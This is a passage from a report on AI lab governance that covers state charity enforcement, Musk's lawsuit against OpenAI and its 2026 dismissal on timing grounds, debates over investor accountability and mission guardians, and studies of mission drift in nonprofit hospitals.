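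The state charity offices that enforce these duties are small. *State Regulation and Enforcement in the Charitable Sector* (Lott, Boris and colleagues, 2016) counted about 355 full-time-equivalent staff across the country. Nearly a third of the jurisdictions had less than one full-time position. The United States had more than a million charities at the time, or roughly 3,000 for each employee.

California has one of the larger offices, but it also has a very large caseload. About 60,000 charities renewed their registrations there each year, according to the US Supreme Court's 2021 opinion in *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta*. At the 2016 trial in that case, a state official testified to about 540 investigations over ten years, or roughly one a week. Delaware does not require charities to register before asking the public for donations, so its attorney general has no similar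 set of annual filings.

An understaffed office can still concentrate on one important case. The attorneys general of California and Delaware spent more than a year reviewing OpenAI's restructuring before reaching agreements with the company. Understaffing matters more when the case involves a small AI lab with no press coverage, or an overpriced contract at a large one.

The other directors are better placed to notice a problem. A Delaware director can inspect any records reasonably related to the job, and SB 21 did not narrow that right. An honest director could read the data-center contract, object to it and alert the attorney general. But the rest of the board could outvote that director and, where directors choose their own successors, could decline to reelect that director.

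It is less clear whether a lone director could sue. In *Schoon v. Smith* (2008), the Delaware Supreme Court refused to let a director of a stock corporation bring a derivative suit, partly because its stockholders could bring one. That reasoning does not settle the question for a charity with no stockholders or voting members. California law, by contrast, lets a director or officer sue over a breach of charitable trust. Members of a nonprofit may be able to elect directors and bring derivative suits much as stockholders do, but many charities have no members.

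The Internal Revenue Service requires disclosure and can impose some unusually specific penalties. Most sizable charities must file a public Form 990 each year. The form lists executives' pay and many dealings with insiders, so the data-center contract should appear there. With extensions, though, a charity can file more than ten months after its tax year ends.

An insider who receives too much from a charity must return the excess and pay a 25 percent tax on it. A chief executive overpaid by $500 million would owe $125 million in tax, plus a further 200 percent tax of $1 billion if the money was not returned in time. Directors who knowingly approved the overpayment would owe 10 percent, but the law caps their combined tax at $20,000 for each transaction.

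The IRS can also revoke a charity's tax exemption, but this punishes the charity for what its insiders did. The IRS examines few tax-exempt organizations, about 0.7 percent of them in 2013, according to the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency. These rules mainly protect charitable money, and they would not require the lab to restore its safety tests either.

Under the traditional American rule, donors cannot sue a charity for misusing their gifts unless they kept some special interest, such as a right to get the property back. A donor who simply gives $100 to a university cannot sue it over its investment policy. The rule protects charities from constant lawsuits, but it leaves much of the enforcement to the attorney general.

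### Musk's standing to sue OpenAI

Musk tried to enforce OpenAI's charitable purpose as a donor. He gave about $38 million, including $5 million a quarter in 2016 and 2017 and $12.7 million toward office rent until September 2020, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*. The order also describes a dispute over OpenAI's structure in September 2017, when Musk told his co-founders that he would stop paying unless they committed to remaining a nonprofit. Altman replied that he was still enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure.

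In private notes that November, Greg Brockman, another co-founder, wrote that if they were turning into a "b-corp" three months later, "then it was a lie." Musk left the board in February 2018. OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 and moved its employees and nearly all its intellectual property there. Microsoft invested $1 billion that year and in January 2023 agreed to invest another $10 billion.

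Musk sued OpenAI in federal court in August 2024, after an earlier suit in state court. He eventually brought 26 claims, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers divided them so that the claims about OpenAI's charitable purpose could go to trial early.

In March 2025 Judge Gonzalez Rogers refused to halt OpenAI's planned restructuring. Musk and a fellow plaintiff, the former OpenAI director Shivon Zilis, had accused OpenAI's directors of self-dealing, but they lacked standing to make that complaint because neither was still involved in the organization (Fortune, 2025). *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motions to Dismiss* (Gonzalez Rogers, 2025) then dismissed their derivative claims for the same reason, so a former director and major donor could not sue on the nonprofit's behalf.

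Musk could still sue over his own gifts. He argued that his donations had created a charitable trust, meaning that OpenAI could use the money only for a particular purpose. OpenAI (2025) argued that there was no such trust and that a donor had no standing to enforce one anyway.

Judge Gonzalez Rogers disagreed about standing in January 2026. She relied on a 1964 California Supreme Court ruling that people with a "special interest" in a charitable trust could sue alongside the attorney general. She also relied on a later California appeals court decision that let a donor sue UCLA's fundraising foundation over the terms of a gift for a professorship. Her third source was the current *Restatement of Trusts*, an influential summary of the law by legal scholars, which lists the person who created a charitable trust among those who may enforce it. The previous edition had expressly excluded that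 person.

OpenAI also objected that Musk had given much of the money through donor-advised funds, which are accounts at a sponsoring charity that legally owns the money but usually follows the donor's advice. OpenAI argued that he therefore could not enforce those gifts. The judge disagreed, saying that the funds had given to OpenAI on Musk's advice and that the opposite rule would make many charitable gifts much harder to enforce.

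OpenAI also argued that Delaware law should decide who could sue a Delaware nonprofit. Gonzalez Rogers applied California law because OpenAI had its headquarters, main activities and charitable assets there. If other courts follow this ruling, an AI charity could not avoid California's rules on standing just by incorporating in Delaware.

But donor standing is narrow. A gift for something specific, such as medical research, can create a trust, but a gift for a charity's general purposes does not. Musk said he gave on the conditions that OpenAI stay a nonprofit and make its technology open source. OpenAI said he had attached no conditions. The judge left that dispute for trial, and her ruling does not help donors who give without conditions.

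### The trial and the time limit

Less than three weeks before the trial, Musk changed what he was asking for. In January he had sought more than $100 billion for himself, according to a court brief by OpenAI (2026). In April he asked instead for the defendants' gains to go to OpenAI's nonprofit. He also asked the court to remove Altman and Brockman, undo the 2025 restructuring and supervise OpenAI's future deals.

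The new request sounded more like protecting a charity, but OpenAI pointed out that a suit to recover money for the nonprofit would be a derivative suit, which the judge had already ruled Musk could not bring. It added that under California law only a director, enough of the members or the attorney general could ask a court to remove a nonprofit's director. The rules on standing awkwardly gave a donor a clearer right to seek money for himself than for the charity.

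The trial began in Oakland on April 27, 2026. The jury heard 11 days of testimony from more than 20 witnesses, according to Local News Matters' *The jury leaves us hanging*. Before the trial, Ofir and Levine-Schnur wrote on the CLS Blue Sky Blog that they expected the outcome to depend on whether jurors believed that OpenAI's leaders had made enforceable promises to Musk.

On May 18, after less than two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late, so they did not reach the merits of his claims. The jury was advisory, and Gonzalez Rogers could have rejected its finding. She accepted it at once and dismissed the claims, saying "a substantial amount of evidence" supported it, Michigan Public (2026) reported.

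According to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission*, Musk had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two years to sue for unjust enrichment, the claim that the defendants had unfairly kept a benefit at his expense. Each period starts when the plaintiff discovers the wrong or has good reason to discover it. Since Musk sued in August 2024, the trust claim was too late if he should have known about the alleged breach by August 2021.

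Musk said he had understood the full extent of the change only in 2023, when OpenAI announced its $10 billion deal with Microsoft. But Altman had sent him a draft of the for-profit subsidiary's terms in August 2018 and a draft announcement in March 2019, and in September 2020 Musk had written publicly that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft." Musk responded that OpenAI had changed gradually and had not told him how much it had moved out of the nonprofit. Judge Gonzalez Rogers had thought in January that a jury could reasonably accept either account.

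Time limits are a particular problem for anyone suing to stop mission drift, because drift tends to be gradual. A donor may not have enough evidence to sue after the first worrying change, but may miss the deadline by waiting for more. Musk's case was unusually clear, though, because he had complained in public almost four years before he sued.

| Claim | Against | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
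| Breach of an express contract | OpenAI and Altman | The judge dismissed it in May 2025 because no single document formed a contract |
| Breach of fiduciary duty, on the nonprofit's behalf | Altman and Brockman | The judge dismissed it in May 2025 for lack of standing |
| Fraud and constructive fraud | OpenAI, Altman and Brockman | They survived in January 2026 but were not among the claims the jury decided |
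| Breach of charitable trust | OpenAI, Altman and Brockman | Rejected as too late in May 2026 |
| Unjust enrichment | OpenAI, Altman and Brockman | Rejected as too late in May 2026 |
| Aiding the breach of trust | Microsoft | It failed along with the trust claim |
| Antitrust claims | OpenAI, Microsoft and others | The judge set them aside for a second phase |

Musk promised to appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. He said the verdict set a precedent "to loot charities," as quoted in *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI* (Washington Examiner). His lead lawyer, Steven Molo, planned to ask permission to appeal before the remaining claims were decided. In late May, Musk's lawyers were preparing the appeal and a possible antitrust phase, according to *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about antitrust claims* (Swift, 2026).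 Appeals courts rarely overturn findings of fact, and the date by which Musk should have known about the change is largely a question of fact. He would have a better chance if he could show that the judge gave the jury incorrect instructions on the time limit.

### What the verdict left undecided

The jurors answered only the timing questions on their verdict form, as The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026) notes. They did not decide whether Musk's gifts had created a charitable trust, whether OpenAI had broken the terms of such a trust by moving its work into a for-profit company, or whether Altman and Brockman had unjustly enriched themselves.

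Microsoft's role is also unresolved. Gonzalez Rogers had found enough evidence for a jury to consider whether Microsoft knew it was helping with a breach, but the question became moot because there was no timely claim against OpenAI. According to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*, the jurors also did not reach OpenAI's "unclean hands" defense, which was that Musk had lost any right to relief by trying to hire away its staff for a rival business.

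The jury rejected Musk's account of when he learned about the change, but it made no finding about whether OpenAI had stayed true to its mission. Both sides have therefore claimed more than the jury found. Musk said after the verdict that the only open question was when Altman and Brockman had stolen a charity. OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, said that the jury had found Musk's accounts to be "stories, not facts."

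The ruling on donor standing is also unsettled, because it comes from a single federal trial judge interpreting California law. It does not bind California's courts, and Delaware's courts could take the traditional view. Even if other judges follow the ruling, few donors could afford a case like this one, and fewer would have years of emails with the founders about the terms of their gifts.

The verdict does not prevent the attorneys general from suing, since neither was a party at the trial, and they would not have to show that Musk sued on time. California's attorney general has ten years, not three, to bring a case over a charitable trust. For the assets that OpenAI moved out of its nonprofit in 2019, that period would run until about 2029. However, a lawsuit seems unlikely now that both attorneys general have approved the restructuring.

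## The argument that investors make boards more accountable

Elon Musk's donations to OpenAI gave him no vote on who ran it, and his lawsuit failed because he sued too late. Critics of nonprofits see a general problem here, and they think investors solve it. Applied to AI labs, their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Managers whom nobody watches tend to serve themselves.
2. Stockholders have a reason to watch, because their own money is at stake, and they can replace the directors.
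3. A nonprofit's directors choose their own successors, and nobody with money at stake can replace them.
4. Therefore, the corporate form disciplines a lab's leaders better than the nonprofit form does.

The worry about managers goes back at least to 1932, when Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means observed that the executives of large American companies no longer owned them and had almost complete discretion while in office. Hwang and Lund explain that companies have since relied on two remedies. Companies pay executives partly in stock, so that executives gain when stockholders do, and stockholders can vote out the directors if that fails. A nonprofit can use neither remedy, and it also lacks a share price, which gives outsiders at least a rough measure of how well a company's leaders are doing.

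### Who makes the argument

In a 2020 article that Hwang and Lund discuss at length, law professors Lucian Bebchuk and Roberto Tallarita defended accountability to stockholders against proposals that corporate directors serve employees, customers and communities for their own sake. These groups' interests often conflict, so directors told to serve all of them could justify almost any decision. Bebchuk and Tallarita expect such directors to become less diligent, which would eventually hurt the groups the proposals were meant to help. The two professors would instead protect these groups through laws and regulations.

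A nonprofit's directors owe much the same duties as a company's. But Peter Molk and Daniel Sokol argued in 2021 that boards, owners and outside monitors make those duties effective at companies and not at nonprofits.

Neither article was about AI labs. Tallarita did write about OpenAI in 2023, but he worried that investors would have too much influence. According to *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026), he warned that a lab that needed so much cash would "struggle to tame the profit motive" whatever its structure.

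Jesse Fried, a law professor at Harvard, and Idan Reiter, a researcher there, come closer to making this argument about AI labs. They study companies that raise money from investors and then let mission guardians overrule them. Mission guardians are directors or trustees whom investors did not choose and who can put the mission ahead of investors. Fried and Reiter call them "agents without principals" because they act on behalf of humanity, which cannot instruct or dismiss them.

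Critics usually say that mission guardians do too little, because they have no financial reason to pursue the mission and face constant pressure from investors, founders and employees who own stock. Fried and Reiter agree but add that guardians can also do too much, causing "double trouble" when they hurt investors and bring about the opposite of what they wanted. They say this happened at Ben & Jerry's in 2021 and at OpenAI in 2023, and they doubt that directors chosen by investors would have caused either crisis.

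Even so, these scholars do not claim that the public would be safer if AI labs were ordinary stock corporations. Fried and Reiter say they do not know whether OpenAI's guardians are good for society, and they see possible benefits in having guardians inside AI companies. They recommend only that a large enough majority of investors be able to remove the guardians, as Anthropic's structure allows.

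### Ben & Jerry's and Unilever

Ben & Jerry's is a Vermont ice cream maker known for supporting progressive causes. By 1999 its stock had fallen nearly 50 percent from its peak, and in 2000 the consumer goods company Unilever bought it. To close the deal, Unilever agreed to fill two of the 11 board seats and leave the other nine to independent directors who chose their own successors. Only a majority of the independent directors could remove one of them.

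Under the agreement, Unilever appointed the chief executive and ran finances and operations. The board had primary responsibility for the social mission and the brand's integrity, and it could block uses of the trademark that it reasonably considered inconsistent with that integrity. The two sides kept their disputes private for about 20 years. By the board's account, its objections stopped Unilever from closing a plant in Waterbury, Vermont, in 2008.

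The public break was over Israel. A local businessman, Avi Zinger, had made and sold the ice cream there under license since the late 1980s, and his sales territory included land that Israel has occupied since 1967. From about 2014, activists pressed the board to end sales in the occupied territories.

On July 19, 2021, over Unilever's objections, Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in the occupied territories and would not renew Zinger's license when it expired at the end of 2022. The chief executive, a Unilever appointee, had added a line saying the ice cream would stay in Israel "through a different arrangement." The board told NBC that the line did not reflect its position. Leaving only the occupied territories would have been hard because Israeli law forbids companies to refuse customers based on where they live.

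At least six US states ordered their pension funds to sell their Unilever holdings, and Zinger, who needed Ben & Jerry's consent to renew his license, sued. In June 2022 Unilever settled by giving him ownership of the business in Israel and the occupied territories, with the right to make and sell the ice cream there indefinitely under its Hebrew and Arabic names. The directors had wanted to end those sales.

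The board sued Unilever the next month. Under a settlement that December, Unilever agreed to buy almonds from Palestinian farmers and to give $5 million to human rights groups. The two sides were soon disputing those payments too, and the board sued again in November 2024.

Unilever spun off its ice cream brands as the Magnum Ice Cream Company in late 2025. Magnum then imposed a nine-year term limit that forced out Anuradha Mittal, the chair of Ben & Jerry's board, and two other independent directors. The rest resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct. The former directors are challenging the changes in court.

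Fried and Reiter show convincingly that the directors failed to stop the sales. Their evidence of harm to investors is weaker. They say Unilever quickly lost almost $10 billion in market value, but the company had just reported disappointing results, and a news article they cite for the fall attributes it to rising commodity costs. They also mention the departure of Unilever's chief executive, but that followed a failed attempt to buy part of the drugmaker GSK.

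The lawsuits and divestments are easier to trace to the board's decision, but the divestments were small for a company worth about $150 billion. New York's pension fund, for example, held $111 million of Unilever stock, less than 0.1 percent of the company. Fried also discloses having been an expert witness in an arbitration related to one of the disputes the paper discusses.

*Preserving Social Mission in Corporate Demergers* (van den Hoek, 2025) is more favorable. It finds that the board's formal control was "surprisingly resilient" in protecting the social mission and worked far better than ordinary contractual promises. On this account, Ben & Jerry's made its decisive mistake in 2000, when it sold itself to Unilever. Magnum has since emptied the board, which makes the arrangement look less resilient, though by then it had lasted 25 years.

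### The dismissal and return of Sam Altman

In November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board controlled a for-profit subsidiary in which Microsoft held a 49 percent stake. Microsoft had committed up to $13 billion but had no seat on the board. OpenAI had warned investors that it would be wise to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation."

The board had six members. Altman, the chief executive, and Greg Brockman, who chaired the board, were founders who ran the company. The others were Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, a former Facebook executive; Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher; and Tasha McCauley, a management scientist.

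On November 17, the other directors fired Altman on a video call that did not include Brockman. They announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with them but gave no details. Microsoft learned of the decision only minutes before the public did. Brockman resigned in protest.

Microsoft, other investors and OpenAI's senior managers pressed the board to take Altman back. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told the directors that their duty could not be to let the company die. One director, whom Hwang and Lund identify as Toner, replied that destroying the company could be consistent with the mission.

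The board held out at first and hired a new interim chief executive, Emmett Shear, on November 19. Microsoft then offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who wanted to follow them. The next day more than 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned and Altman returned. Sutskever, who had helped remove Altman, also signed it.

On November 22, the board gave in and Altman became chief executive again. Of the directors who had dismissed him, only D'Angelo kept his seat. Neither Microsoft nor the employees could vote the directors out, but the directors needed the staff to run the lab.

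Many early press reports described the dismissal as a fight over safety, and Fried and Reiter think safety was at least part of the reason. But a later independent review found that the cause was a breakdown in trust, not concern about AI safety (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*).

Hwang and Lund also blame personal conflicts. The directors felt Altman had excluded them from important discussions, and Sutskever resented a colleague's promotion to his own level. Altman had objected to an academic paper by Toner that compared OpenAI unfavorably with Anthropic. Hwang and Lund conclude that the board had little more than "bruised egos" to justify its decision.

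If the review is right, the directors' zeal for the mission did not cause the crisis, and OpenAI is a weaker example of directors taking their mission too far. Any board might dismiss a chief executive it no longer trusted. But the finding gives some support to the older complaint that nonprofit boards lack accountability, because directors who faced no election made a major decision without warning their largest investor or explaining it to their staff.

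Fried and Reiter reply that the result was bad in two ways, whatever the motive. Altman stayed, while Sutskever and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, eventually left to start competing companies. Fried and Reiter count both among OpenAI's more safety-minded leaders and suggest that their departure may have made OpenAI less safe. That is possible, but both might have left anyway. And the field as a whole doesn't necessarily become more dangerous when safety-minded staff start a new lab, as Anthropic's founders did in 2021.

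### What two cases can show

Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI show that guardians can hurt or endanger investors and fail by their own standards, and that investors may be unable to vote them out. These two cases can't show how often this happens. Fried and Reiter find only three companies with the kind of guardians they mean: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. Their count excludes Patagonia, which has no outside investors, and foundation-controlled companies such as Hershey and Novo Nordisk, whose foundations depend on the company's profits. These exclusions make sense for a study of conflict between mission and profit.

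The argument also lacks a comparison of how often guardians and ordinary boards fail, so it doesn't show that guardians are riskier. Ordinary boards have crises too. Stockholders elected the directors of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001 after hiding its debts.

The claim that directors chosen by investors would have avoided both crises is more plausible for Ben & Jerry's than for OpenAI. A board chosen by Unilever is very unlikely to have ended sales in the occupied territories over Unilever's objections. At OpenAI, directors chosen by investors might well have fired a chief executive they considered dishonest, though they would probably have consulted Microsoft first.

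Both boards also lost partly because they had less power than they seemed to think. Unilever could hand the Israeli business to Zinger, and OpenAI's employees could move to Microsoft. Fried and Reiter conclude that guardians should be easier to remove. Someone who cared more about the mission could use the same two cases to argue that guardians need more power, or at least a better sense of the limits of their power.

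### When investors want the wrong thing

The main objection to the accountability argument is that investors hold a board accountable for returns, so a board that serves investors better can do more harm to everyone else.

Suppose a lab worth $100 billion could earn an extra $3 billion by releasing a model now, with a 1 percent chance that the release causes $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, so the release is a bad bet for society. But the stockholders cannot lose more than the $100 billion their shares are worth, so their expected loss is at most $1 billion, which leaves them about $2 billion ahead. Directors who serve the stockholders faithfully will therefore release the model, while directors whom nobody watches might or might not.

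The conflict is smaller when the harm also hurts the company. A lab whose chatbot leaks customers' files will lose customers, so its investors have good reason to demand better security. Investor pressure is much less reliable when the victims aren't customers or when the damage could exceed everything the lab owns.

Hwang and Lund use Amazon as an example of a company choosing revenue over an ethical objection. In 2018, more than 450 Amazon employees signed a letter asking the company to stop selling facial recognition software to the police. Amazon refused, citing the value that people got from the product. Hwang and Lund think employees can achieve little at an ordinary company when their demands conflict with profit. The comparison with OpenAI is uneven, though, because nearly all of OpenAI's staff signed their letter, while the signers at Amazon were a tiny part of its workforce.

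Investors do not want a catastrophe, and Fried and Reiter expect that most of Anthropic's stockholders would not strongly oppose directors who put the mission first when humanity was really in danger. That seems right if the danger is obvious. But a board will more often face a small risk that its own experts disagree about, while the revenue from a release is fairly certain.

They also point out that restraint at one lab may achieve little, because competitors without guardians will quickly take up whatever it abandons. This is a serious objection to relying on guardians, but it is no reason to think investors would make any lab more careful.

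Bebchuk and Tallarita's preferred solution is regulation. In the example, a law could ban the release or make it unprofitable, so that serving stockholders faithfully would no longer lead to the harmful choice. The case for investor control therefore depends heavily on how good the law is, and Fried and Reiter concede that governments have limited ability to regulate such a fast-changing technology.

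A board is not necessarily safer without investors. Directors who don't have to maximize returns can be more careful, but they can also use their freedom to pursue prestige, build the largest possible model or promote a political cause.

### Why customers might trust a nonprofit

Hansmann argued that nonprofits protect buyers who cannot judge what they are buying. His view offers a reason to do without stockholders that is separate from harm to outsiders. He called the underlying problem "contract failure." Buyers dealing with a profit-seeking seller need to be able to compare offers, agree on clear terms and check that the seller delivered. If they can, a seller who cheats will lose business.

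A nursing home resident may be too frail to judge the care or complain about it, and an insurer often pays the bill. The owner of a for-profit home could cut the night staff and keep the savings. A nonprofit home's managers could cut staff too, but they have less reason to because they are not allowed to pay themselves the profits. Hansmann sees this ban as a second, broader contract that protects customers when the ordinary one fails.

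Hansmann accepted that nonprofits have agency costs, since managers with no claim on the profits may waste supplies or respond slowly to demand. But he claimed that customers do better with a somewhat wasteful nonprofit when they have little other protection.

The theory doesn't explain why nonprofits control some brewers and furniture makers, and it weakens when customers have better information. Parents choosing a college can now consult rankings and professional advisers, so they have less need to rely on its nonprofit status. Some customers may never notice the legal form. Hwang and Lund suspect that patients choose hospitals mainly by distance, doctors and insurance.

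Hansmann also expected drug companies not to be nonprofits, because each purchase is small and customers can easily switch. Several drug companies now operate as nonprofits or under foundations. In later work with Steen Thomsen, Hansmann acknowledged that contract failure does not explain the success of foundation-owned companies.

Customers of an AI lab can easily compare its chatbot with a competitor's, but they cannot inspect its safety work. Customers who care about safety therefore have some reason to prefer a nonprofit lab, but that reason is weaker if the people running the lab own stock in a for-profit subsidiary and can profit from skipping tests.

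The theory has a larger gap when applied to AI, because Hansmann was concerned with sellers who cheat their customers, and AI can also harm people who are not customers. If a criminal uses a model to attack a hospital's computers, the lab has delivered what its customer wanted. The hospital's patients had no contract with the lab, and whether they trust it would not affect its sales.

### Purpose as a substitute for stockholders

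Hwang and Lund challenge the accountability argument more directly. They argue that an organization can keep its managers honest and hardworking without stockholders if its people believe in its purpose.

A purpose can help managers make difficult choices. Patagonia, the outdoor clothing company, says it exists to save the planet. It has expanded its repair and used-clothing programs even though they reduce sales of new clothes. A manager told only to maximize profit would have had no clear way to decide whether to expand them, because they might also strengthen the brand.

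A purpose can also motivate people. Psychologists and economists have found that rewards can "crowd out" the wish to do a job well for its own sake, especially when outsiders set the targets. People may work harder, or accept lower pay, if they know their effort will serve a cause rather than fund shareholders' dividends.

Hwang and Lund cite a study of nearly 500,000 people at 429 firms, which linked a clear sense of purpose to better financial results and stock performance. Because companies with stock returns have stockholders, the study suggests that purpose and stockholder monitoring can work together, but not that one can replace the other. The link may also exist because people find it easier to believe in a company that is doing well.

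Finally, people who care about a purpose may defend it. Hwang and Lund see the revolt at OpenAI as an example, in which committed employees stopped a reckless board. But many employees also had a financial stake in the company, whose value was collapsing. Fried and Reiter cite a 2025 *Harvard Law Review* note that calls such employees "superstakeholders" and predicts that they will care more about profit than about the mission. Altman's return served both interests, so the revolt doesn't show which mattered more to them. A protest that cost the employees money would be better evidence that they were defending the mission.

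Hwang and Lund don't expect purpose to work everywhere. Employees have to believe the purpose is genuine, and they are less likely to if investors have a strong influence or if managers' pay depends on the stock price. The purpose should also be specific. Competition for customers and workers helps, because a wasteful organization can lose them even if it has no stockholders. Large donors can cause trouble if they have their own plans. In 2018, for example, Musk said that the best path for OpenAI was to sell itself to Tesla, which he ran.

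The leading AI labs meet only some of these conditions. They compete hard for customers and researchers, and many of their employees seem to believe in the mission. But the labs need enormous capital, and they pay their staff partly in stock. "Benefiting humanity" is also too vague to settle many disputes. For example, in November 2023, Toner thought the mission might justify destroying the company, while employees accused the board in their letter of undermining the mission by firing Altman.

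An organization can also make its directors answer to outsiders who are not investors. Hwang and Lund describe Det Norske Veritas, a Norwegian company that inspects and certifies ships and belongs to a foundation. A council of 45 people chooses the foundation's board. Employees have seven seats on the council, organizations such as associations of shipowners and marine insurers appoint another 19, and the council elects the rest. Insurers pay when ships sink, so they have a financial interest in safety. An AI lab could try something similar, but it would have to decide which groups should represent everyone its models might harm.

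### Where the two sides disagree

Both sides agree that managers may serve themselves if nobody watches them, and that stockholders have the motive and usually the power to watch. They also agree that most nonprofit boards choose their own successors. Hwang and Lund dispute only whether stockholders are the best or only people to watch managers. That question is about how well organizations are run, so the records of nonprofit hospitals and foundation-owned companies can help answer it.

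For AI labs, the more important disagreement is over the argument's unstated premise that leaders who answer to investors will treat outsiders at least as well as leaders who do not. Without that premise, the argument shows only that stock corporations serve their investors better, which few people would deny. Bebchuk and Tallarita rely on regulation to protect outsiders. Fried and Reiter leave the question open.

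The most useful evidence on whether nonprofit boards protect outsiders better than investor-elected boards would be how often each chose to do so when it was expensive. Evidence about wasted money or badly handled dismissals cannot settle the question, because a board may be careless with money and cautious about releasing models, or the reverse.

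## Evidence on mission drift in nonprofits

Too few AI labs exist to compare how often boards under each legal form gave up money to protect outsiders. American hospitals are the best substitute. Nonprofits, for-profit companies and governments all run hospitals that offer similar services and file detailed annual reports. Some services lose money and mainly help people who cannot pay, so researchers can check whether a hospital keeps providing them.

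### How to measure drift

Researchers look for drift in a hospital's services, prices, executive pay and charitable spending, and in whether it stays open. Most often, they look at care that loses money. *Corporate Behavior When Running the Firm for Stakeholders* (Herpfer, Lin and Maturana, 2024) reports that in 2017 Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes, paid hospitals only about 87 cents for each dollar they spent treating its patients. Emergency rooms also lose money, because they treat people who cannot pay.

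Whether nonprofit hospitals do more for the poor than for-profit ones can depend on the measure used. *Control Without Ownership* (Lewellen, Phillips and Sertsios, 2025) compared 3,209 nonprofit hospitals with 1,082 for-profit ones between 2001 and 2018. Medicaid patients made up 18.9 percent of admissions at the nonprofits and 16.5 percent at the for-profits, so the nonprofits seem to do somewhat more for the poor. But charity care, meaning free or discounted treatment for patients who cannot pay, made up 1.7 percent of operating expenses at the nonprofits and 1.8 percent at the for-profits.

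Measures of quality can conflict too. *Hospital Financial Structure and Unplanned Rehospitalization Following Acute Myocardial Infarction* found that heart attack patients at for-profit hospitals were slightly less likely to die during their stay than those at nonprofits (6.26 percent versus 6.53 percent), but more likely to be readmitted to a hospital within 30 days.

Survival rates are especially hard to interpret. About 0.9 percent of the for-profit hospitals that Lewellen and colleagues studied closed each year, and the rate for comparable nonprofits was 0.7 percentage points lower. The nonprofits may have stayed open because their towns needed them, or because nobody had the power to close a badly run hospital.

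All these figures compare one group of hospitals with another, so they don't measure drift, which is a change over time. A nonprofit hospital may treat more poor patients than a nearby for-profit hospital and still treat far fewer than it did 20 years ago.

### Why simple comparisons mislead

*Patient Outcomes and Nurse Understaffing in For-Profit Hospitals* reports that 71 percent of nurses at for-profit hospitals said their staffing was unsafe, compared with 54 percent at nonprofits. The profit motive may explain much of that gap, but so may differences in the kind of hospital. According to the same study, for-profit hospitals are less likely to be large or to be major teaching hospitals, and fewer of them are in rural areas.

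Nonprofit and for-profit centers also have different patients. *Confounders of mortality and hospitalization rate calculations* covers about 400,000 patients at American dialysis centers. Patients at nonprofit centers were hospitalized 5 percent less often than those at for-profit centers. Among patients with fuller records, the gap disappeared once the researchers accounted for several other differences, including whether patients had seen a kidney specialist before starting dialysis.

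The evidence on nursing homes has the same problem, although it is more consistent. A 2009 review in the *BMJ* by Vikram Comondore and colleagues covered 82 studies. Every statistically significant difference favored nonprofit homes in 40 of the studies and for-profit homes in three. On average, the nonprofits had about 11 percent more staff, or better-qualified staff, and fewer residents with pressure sores. But most of the studies compared different homes, so they cannot show that a home would get worse if it switched from nonprofit to for-profit.

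Conversions give better evidence, because the same hospital in the same town operates first under one form and then under another. They are also fairly common. Cutler and Jill Horwitz counted 330 nonprofit hospitals that became for-profit between 1970 and 1995, about 7 percent of the total.

Nonprofit hospitals usually convert to for-profit status after years of losses. If care gets worse afterward, it might have worsened anyway, and if it improves, the new owner's money may be the reason. A good study therefore has to separate the effect of the legal form from the effect of the hospital's earlier troubles.

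### What happens after a hospital converts

Picone, Chou and Sloan (2002), in *Are for-profit hospital conversions harmful to patients and to Medicare?*, tracked deaths among patients aged 65 and over from 1984 to 1995. They used records of 73,503 admissions at 3,645 hospitals, 133 of which became for-profit. They compared each hospital with itself at several points before and after conversion, to avoid blaming conversion for a decline that had begun earlier.

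A study of hospitals that became for-profit found that more patients died in the first two years after conversion, while profits rose sharply and staffing fell. The increase in deaths was much smaller from the third year on, and there was no similar increase when for-profit hospitals gave up that status. The study's suggested explanation is that a hospital seeking profit cuts what patients can't see, such as tests and discharge planning, and spends on nicer rooms. Hansmann expected nonprofits to protect this kind of quality. But only 2,592 of the admissions studied were at hospitals that became for-profit, a small number for measuring changes in death rates.

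A later study by Joynt, Orav and Jha found no such harm. *Hospital 'For-Profit' Conversion* reports that the study compared 237 hospitals that converted to for-profit status in the 2000s with 631 similar hospitals that did not. Profit margins rose by 2.2 percentage points at the converting hospitals and 0.4 points at the others. Death rates among Medicare patients and the proportion of patients on Medicaid did not change relative to the comparison group, according to *Hospital For-Profit Conversion Doesn't Mean Lower Quality, Study Finds* (Becker's Hospital Review). Jha concluded that a focus on legal form "is a distraction" for anyone trying to improve hospital care, as quoted in *Hospitals converting to for-profit status show better financial health* (Harvard Gazette, 2014).

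That conclusion is too broad for the data, which came from Medicare, the public program mainly for people over 65. The Incidental Economist's *What happens when hospitals flip to for-profit status?* points out that the results may not apply to people with other insurance or none. A hospital that cared only about profit would have the most reason to avoid those patients.

Herpfer and colleagues deal most directly with the problem that struggling hospitals choose to convert. They followed 5,064 hospitals from 1991 to 2019, and 509 of them became for-profit. About half the states have passed laws regulating these conversions. The researchers gave each state one point for requiring the attorney general's approval, one for requiring another agency's approval, and one for requiring a "certificate of need," a permit for major health investments and changes of ownership.

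Fewer hospitals converted in states with higher scores. A single hospital's finances do not determine its state's law, so the researchers could use changes in the law to estimate the effect of conversion itself. This method, called instrumental variables, relies on the assumption that the laws affect patients' care only by making conversions rarer. In support of that assumption, the researchers found that the laws had no clear effect on other hospital mergers and that the results did not depend on states where hospitals had lobbied over the laws.

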